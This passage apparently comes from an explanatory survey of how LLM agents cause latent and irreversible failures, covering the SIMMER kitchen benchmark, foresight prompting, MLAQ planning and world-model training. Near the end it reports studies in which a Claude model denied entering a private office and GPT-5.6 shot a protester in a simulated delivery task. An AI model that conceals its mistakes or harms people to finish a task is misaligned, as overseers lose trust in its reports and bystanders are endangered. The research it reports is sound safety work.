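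The agent could pass that test by learning to repeat every failed action, which is just another fixed routine. Some test games should therefore include failures that repetition can't fix, with messages that distinguish, for example, a slipped grip from a locked cupboard. An agent that uses its feedback would retry after a slipped grip and try something else after finding the cupboard locked.

If practice made no difference, the researchers could ask the agent whether its last action had worked. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent had failed to read the message, while a correct answer followed by the wrong action would suggest the gap between knowing and doing that other experiments have found in fast models.

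Exposure alone may not be enough. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training to make software agents react to surprises, including removing files in the middle of a task and putting them back. None made the agents more likely to use the solutions they found. But these methods trained agents to imitate selected examples. Reinforcement learning on games with silent failures might work better, because an agent that ignored the message would waste steps and lose reward.

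## What can be done about mistakes the environment reports too late or not at all?

In the earlier hot-water example, the robot can delete the rejected kettle step, finish its plan without another error and serve a mug of cold water. This is a latent failure, a mistake that triggers no error when the agent makes it and shows its effect only later. The robot gets its first feedback when the guest complains, after it has finished the plan.

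The robot can fix this by heating the water. Other mistakes are irreversible, like the egg that charred while GPT-6 Astra was still working out its next command. The usual loop of acting, noticing an error and replanning works only if the error appears in an observation and can still be undone. In the terms of the first section, an irreversible mistake puts the whole loss on a single step. Afterwards V(h), the best return still available, is low, so the agent can choose the best remaining action every time and still fail.

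An agent that gets no error message still has some evidence in the history of its own actions. If that history includes cutting raw chicken on a board, and the agent has the background knowledge that raw chicken leaves bacteria behind, it can infer that the board is contaminated even though it looks clean. To use such evidence in time to prevent a mistake, the agent has to predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

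### A simulated kitchen that tracks contamination

*SIMMER*, a benchmark from June 2026, measures how often language models make such mistakes in cooking plans. Its symbolic kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, taken from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables. The researchers count about 46,800 sensible combinations of action and object, compared with about 594 in ALFWorld. GPT-5.4, one of the models they later tested, drafted most of the definitions, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

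A program checks each plan in two phases. In the first, it goes through the actions in order, records every unmet precondition as an immediate failure, and updates the state of the kitchen, including facts that no precondition mentions. In the second, it audits the final state for problems that the plan never resolved. This is how it would treat a plan for chicken with a salad:

| Action | Preconditions | Change in the kitchen |
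|---|---|---|
| Slice raw chicken on the board | Met | The board becomes contaminated |
| Cook the chicken | Met | The chicken is safe to eat |
| Slice vegetables on the same board | Met | The vegetables become contaminated |
| Serve the meal | Met | The audit finds contaminated food |

Washing the board or slicing the vegetables first would prevent the failure. Once the vegetables have touched the board, nothing the agent does can make the salad safe. The checker doesn't count contamination if the agent cooks the food afterwards.

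Unlike most simulators, the checker continues after an immediate failure, so it can find latent failures later in the plan. However, one early mistake can also lead to several recorded errors. The audit looks for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on. It would not detect that a cake lacks baking powder, although the paper uses that as an example of a latent failure. A plan that passes is therefore safe by these rules but may still produce a bad meal.

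### How often the plans failed

Six models each wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, which involve 26.6 actions on average. The models received a full description of the kitchen, including the preconditions and effects of each action, and wrote each plan in full without feedback. The table shows the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each kind. Irreversible failures are a subset of latent ones.

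| Model | Any | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 |

Even the best model wrote only 17 plans without a failure. Most immediate failures were ordinary precondition errors. Models that avoided immediate failures did not necessarily avoid latent ones. GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest rate of immediate failures but the highest rate of latent ones. However, fewer than half of its plans with latent failures contained an irreversible latent failure, compared with 28 of 29 such plans from Claude Opus 4.6.

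Latent failures most often occurred because models lost track of how contamination spreads through contact. Models also left out steps that recipes take for granted, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it. Some neglected the kitchen once the meal was ready, for example by leaving the oven on.

The researchers ran these tests in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting. Much stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the rates are a poor guide to what the best models do now. The comparisons between methods are more likely to hold for newer models.

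### Feedback fixes only what it reports

In the clearest of those comparisons, GPT-5.4 received an update on the state of the kitchen after every step, using two methods described earlier, Inner Monologue and ReAct. The table compares them with two methods without feedback. In self-review, the model corrects its finished draft using a checklist. In foresight, it checks each step before writing it. All figures except those in the last column are average failures per plan.

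| Method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Plans without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue, with feedback | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |
| ReAct, with feedback | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Self-review | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

With ReAct, immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose by 78%. The researchers attribute the rise to the actions that replanning adds, since each one is another chance to create a hazard that doesn't appear in the feedback. Most of the increase was in failures that the agent could still have corrected, which rose from 0.56 to 1.22 per plan, while irreversible ones rose from 0.55 to 0.76.

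An agent that gets through every step without triggering an error can thus be more dangerous than one that gets stuck, because getting stuck can stop an agent before it does harm. For example, a robot that can't open the fridge won't go on to contaminate the salad.

### Checking a step before committing to it

Before each action, the foresight prompt has the model check what it is holding, which containers are open, whether the action's preconditions are met, what the action will change, and whether that change creates a food safety hazard. If the model finds a problem, it revises the step. At the end, it checks that it has left everything in a safe state.

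In one task, GPT-5.4's ordinary plan had the agent touch the bread with unwashed hands after handling raw bacon, and leave the stove on. With foresight, the plan had the agent handle the bread and cheese first, then cook the bacon and turn off the stove.

The paper's headline result is that foresight cut latent failures by up to 72%. That figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, whose average number of latent failures per plan fell from 1.06 to 0.30. The number of plans with at least one latent failure fell much less, from 29 to 20. Within those affected plans, the average number of latent failures fell from between three and four to about one and a half. GPT-5.4 had a larger drop in the number of affected plans, from 56 to 17.

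The prompt may not explain all of the improvement. In the foresight runs, GPT-5.4 also used its high reasoning setting instead of the low one, and Opus could think at length before answering. Among the four models whose settings stayed the same, latent failures per plan fell by only 16% to 26%. Those models are mostly weaker, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone. For GPT-5.4, the paper's main table implies a fall of 0.77 latent failures per plan, but its significance test gives 0.58.

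For the two strongest models, self-review worked about as well as foresight against latent failures. It left 16 affected plans for Opus and 14 for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than foresight did. Foresight's main advantage with these models was preventing immediate failures. It was also more dependable, since it reduced latent failures per plan in all six models, whereas self-review increased them for Gemini 3 Flash.

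Another test split the foresight prompt into two parts. When GPT-5.4 only had to track the state of the kitchen, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures, such as bacterial contamination, stayed at about 1.1. When it only had to answer the safety questions, latent failures halved and immediate ones barely changed.

The safety questions name some of the hazards that the checker scores, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. The result therefore shows that a model can avoid a danger when reminded to look for it. The test gives little evidence about whether a model would avoid hazards the prompt leaves out, and nobody can list every danger in a home.

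### Planning on imagined outcomes

A planner can simulate many sequences of actions and compare where they lead, whereas foresight checks one plan as the model writes it. *Empowering LLM Agents with Zero-Shot Optimal Decision-Making through Q-Learning* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called MLAQ. A language model proposes actions and also serves as the world model, predicting the state that each action would produce.

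MLAQ stores each imagined step as a transition (s, a, r, s′), made up of a state, an action, a reward and the predicted next state. It then applies Q-learning, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of each update, γ is the discount for delay, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Reaching the goal earns 1, so with γ below 1, shorter solutions get higher values. MLAQ decides what to imagine next using a variant of UCB, the bandit algorithm described earlier. It always has the option of asking the language model for an action it hasn't proposed yet.

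A wrong prediction can make a planner choose an impossible shortcut. Suppose a one-armed robot is holding a mug and must put it in a closed cupboard. The working plan has four steps: put the mug down, open the cupboard, pick up the mug and put it in. With γ = 0.9, the first step has a value of 0.9³, or 0.729. If the world model wrongly predicts that the robot can open the cupboard while holding the mug, the plan appears to need only two steps: open the cupboard and put the mug in. Opening the cupboard first then has a value of 0.9, so the planner chooses it.

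When the robot tries to open the cupboard, the environment rejects the action. MLAQ treats real outcomes as the truth, so it replaces the stored prediction with what happened and adds the discrepancy to the world model's prompt. MLAQ now predicts that opening the cupboard will leave the robot where it started, one step later, so the action is worth 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. Putting the mug down first is worth more, so the planner chooses that instead.

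This correction depends on the robot trying the action. If the world model had predicted that a workable shortcut would fail, the planner would have avoided it and the error would have remained uncorrected. The mistake must also show up in what the robot observes. If the world model wrongly predicts that the cutting board will be clean, an observation that includes only the board's location on the counter won't reveal the error.

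MLAQ has the language model check its own proposals to try to catch bad predictions earlier. In a test on a sorting task, the model proposed a valid action 84.4% of the time. Its checker approved 63 of 64 valid actions and 6 of 64 invalid ones. At these rates, about 1.7% of the actions that reach memory would be invalid, compared with 15.6% without the checker. If errors were independent, the chance that an eight-step plan contains only valid actions would be 26% without the checker and 87% with it.

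Chai and colleagues tested MLAQ on BlocksWorld, where the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, and measured how often it reached the goal in the fewest possible steps. On eight-step problems, the full system always did so. The rate fell to 57% without the self-checks, but only to 95% without correction from real outcomes, probably because the rules of BlocksWorld fit into a short manual and left little to correct from real outcomes.

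On problems that need 12 steps, MLAQ found the shortest solution 90% of the time, compared with 9% for RAP, an earlier method that also searches through imagined outcomes. MLAQ had already built up a memory from the easier problems. On the eight-step problems, limiting its memory to the current task lowered its rate from 100% to 87%. In a simulation where several robot arms had to sort objects together, MLAQ succeeded in 98% of tasks, compared with 35% for RoCo, a method in which the robots discuss what to do. The environment had to correct MLAQ 0.06 times per task, compared with 6.41 times for RoCo.

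A kitchen is much harder to predict correctly. *SIMMER* tested RAP with GPT-5.4, and it produced only two or three steps per task when about 25 were needed. Another method translated each task into PDDL for planning software but failed on all 100 tasks because the translations left out safety rules that the tasks didn't state.

### Training a model to predict what happens next

MLAQ leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Training can instead make the model better at predicting the consequences of actions, using data that reinforcement learning already produces but mostly leaves unused. A 30-step attempt usually yields a single reward at the end, but it also shows what happened after each action.

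Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, alternate between the two kinds of learning. Most updates train the model to earn reward, with GRPO or GiGPO. At regular intervals, an extra update trains it to predict the next observation from the current one and the action:

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)]

This loss has the same form as the cloning loss, with the real next observation in place of the expert's action. It should help when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO gets no signal from the rewards, because a failed attempt shows the effects of actions as accurately as a successful one. The method needs no extra attempts and doesn't slow the finished agent.

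With two sizes of Qwen2.5, the extra training raised success on ALFWorld by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points, and the best agent improved from 90.8% to 93.6%. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, the gains were 2.7 to 9.4 points. All eight comparisons showed a gain, but some gains were no larger than the variation between training runs. The baseline scores on ALFWorld are identical to those that Feng and colleagues published for GRPO and GiGPO, so the baseline and the new results probably come from separate experiments.

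Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, studied what happens when the model learns to predict first and to complete tasks afterwards. They compared two ways of teaching prediction to Qwen2.5-7B. One trains the model to reproduce the next observation word for word. The other uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the predicted observation is close enough in meaning to the real one:

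r = 1 if sim(E(ô), E(o)) > η, and 0 otherwise

E turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sim measures how similar two such lists are, ô is the prediction, o is the real observation and η is the threshold. The table shows success on ALFWorld after the model had also trained on the tasks:

| Training before the task stage | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 71.9% |
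| Predicting the next observation word for word | 66.4% | 55.2% |
| Predicting its meaning, by reinforcement learning | 87.0% | 81.8% |

Learning to predict meaning helped most in new settings, where knowing how the environment works should matter more than remembering a routine. Learning to predict exact wording first considerably hurt performance. Xu and colleagues suggest the model may have concentrated on surface patterns in the text.

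TAPO improved success even though it also trains on exact wording. The most likely reason is that its prediction updates come between task updates, so they have less chance to make the model worse at acting. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that adding a prediction loss during the task stage worked better than leaving it out.

The researchers also compared how prediction training and task training changed the model's weights. They split each change to a weight matrix into input directions, which determine what the change responds to, and output directions, which determine what it alters. When they kept only the part of the task training that used the 500 leading input directions of the prediction training, the agent still succeeded in 79.7% of tasks in new settings. When they did the same with output directions, it succeeded in 56.8%, and removing those output directions entirely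 did not reduce success. The agent thus seems to use much the same information about a situation for predicting and acting, but in different ways, so it can gain from learning both.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) takes a third approach. It has the agent explore first, then prompts it for notes on how actions change the environment, where information is located and which clues are reliable. The agent decides when it has explored enough. In a new kitchen, for example, it could note that a cupboard door sticks, before any task depends on opening it.

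All of this training teaches the model to predict what the environment shows it. ALFWorld never mentions bacteria, so an agent could predict every observation there perfectly and still reuse the dirty board. To learn about a hidden consequence, the agent needs an environment that eventually reveals it, and must connect that result with an action many steps earlier.

### When the agent misreads the scene

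A good prediction also requires an accurate view of the current situation. If a robot mistakes a knife for a spoon, it can correctly predict that handing over a spoon is safe and still cause an injury. The handover would succeed, so no error message would stop the robot.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a December study from Anthropic, compared how five recent Claude models behaved in six everyday scenarios, both in text and when controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they read about a situation as a hypothetical, but when they controlled a robot in the same situation, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

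In a written scenario, the people and objects are already identified, whereas a robot has to recognise them from what it perceives. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust safety tests that use only text. It doesn't show how often a household robot would do such things, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures. They warn that the rates do not reflect real-world rates.

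In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 later denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. When the environment reports nothing, the agent's own account may be a person's only way to find out that something went wrong, so concealing even a reversible mistake makes it a latent failure for everyone else.

### What belongs in simulation

The toddler was simulated too, which is why the researchers could run the scenario 100 times. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and if one attempt in a thousand caused a serious accident, the 32,000-attempt training run described earlier would cause 32. When a mistake could injure someone or destroy something valuable, the agent should make it in simulation first.

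Simulation also allows tests that nobody could run otherwise. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models control of a simulated, armed robot whose only job was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The shootings were harmful choices more than misread scenes, and better foresight might not have prevented them. Thirty clean runs offer limited reassurance, because a robot that did harm one time in ten would get through 30 runs without incident about 4% of the time.

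Practice can't teach an agent to avoid a harm that the simulator doesn't check for, such as the slammed mug in the section on training. The checker in *SIMMER* could supply a penalty for contaminated food, although *SIMMER* used it only to evaluate plans. An agent trained with that penalty might still learn only to pass the checker's four audits and neglect every other hazard.

A robot can learn some things only in the physical world, such as how hard to pull a particular cupboard door. Practice there is reasonable when the worst outcome is minor and reversible. For example, a robot can learn to pour with cold water over a sink before anyone lets it carry hot soup. Notes and code from simulated practice, like those in Artificial Analysis's humanoid tests, could give it a starting point.

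For an irreversible action outside simulation, the agent can also stop and ask. Let p be the probability that the action does serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and c the cost of interrupting someone. If the person would always spot the danger, asking is worthwhile when

p · H > c

If the harm is as bad as losing 1,000 steps and asking a question is as bad as losing five, the robot should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure that the action is safe. This rule works only if the robot's confidence is justified, because a robot that has confidently mistaken a knife for a spoon would not ask.
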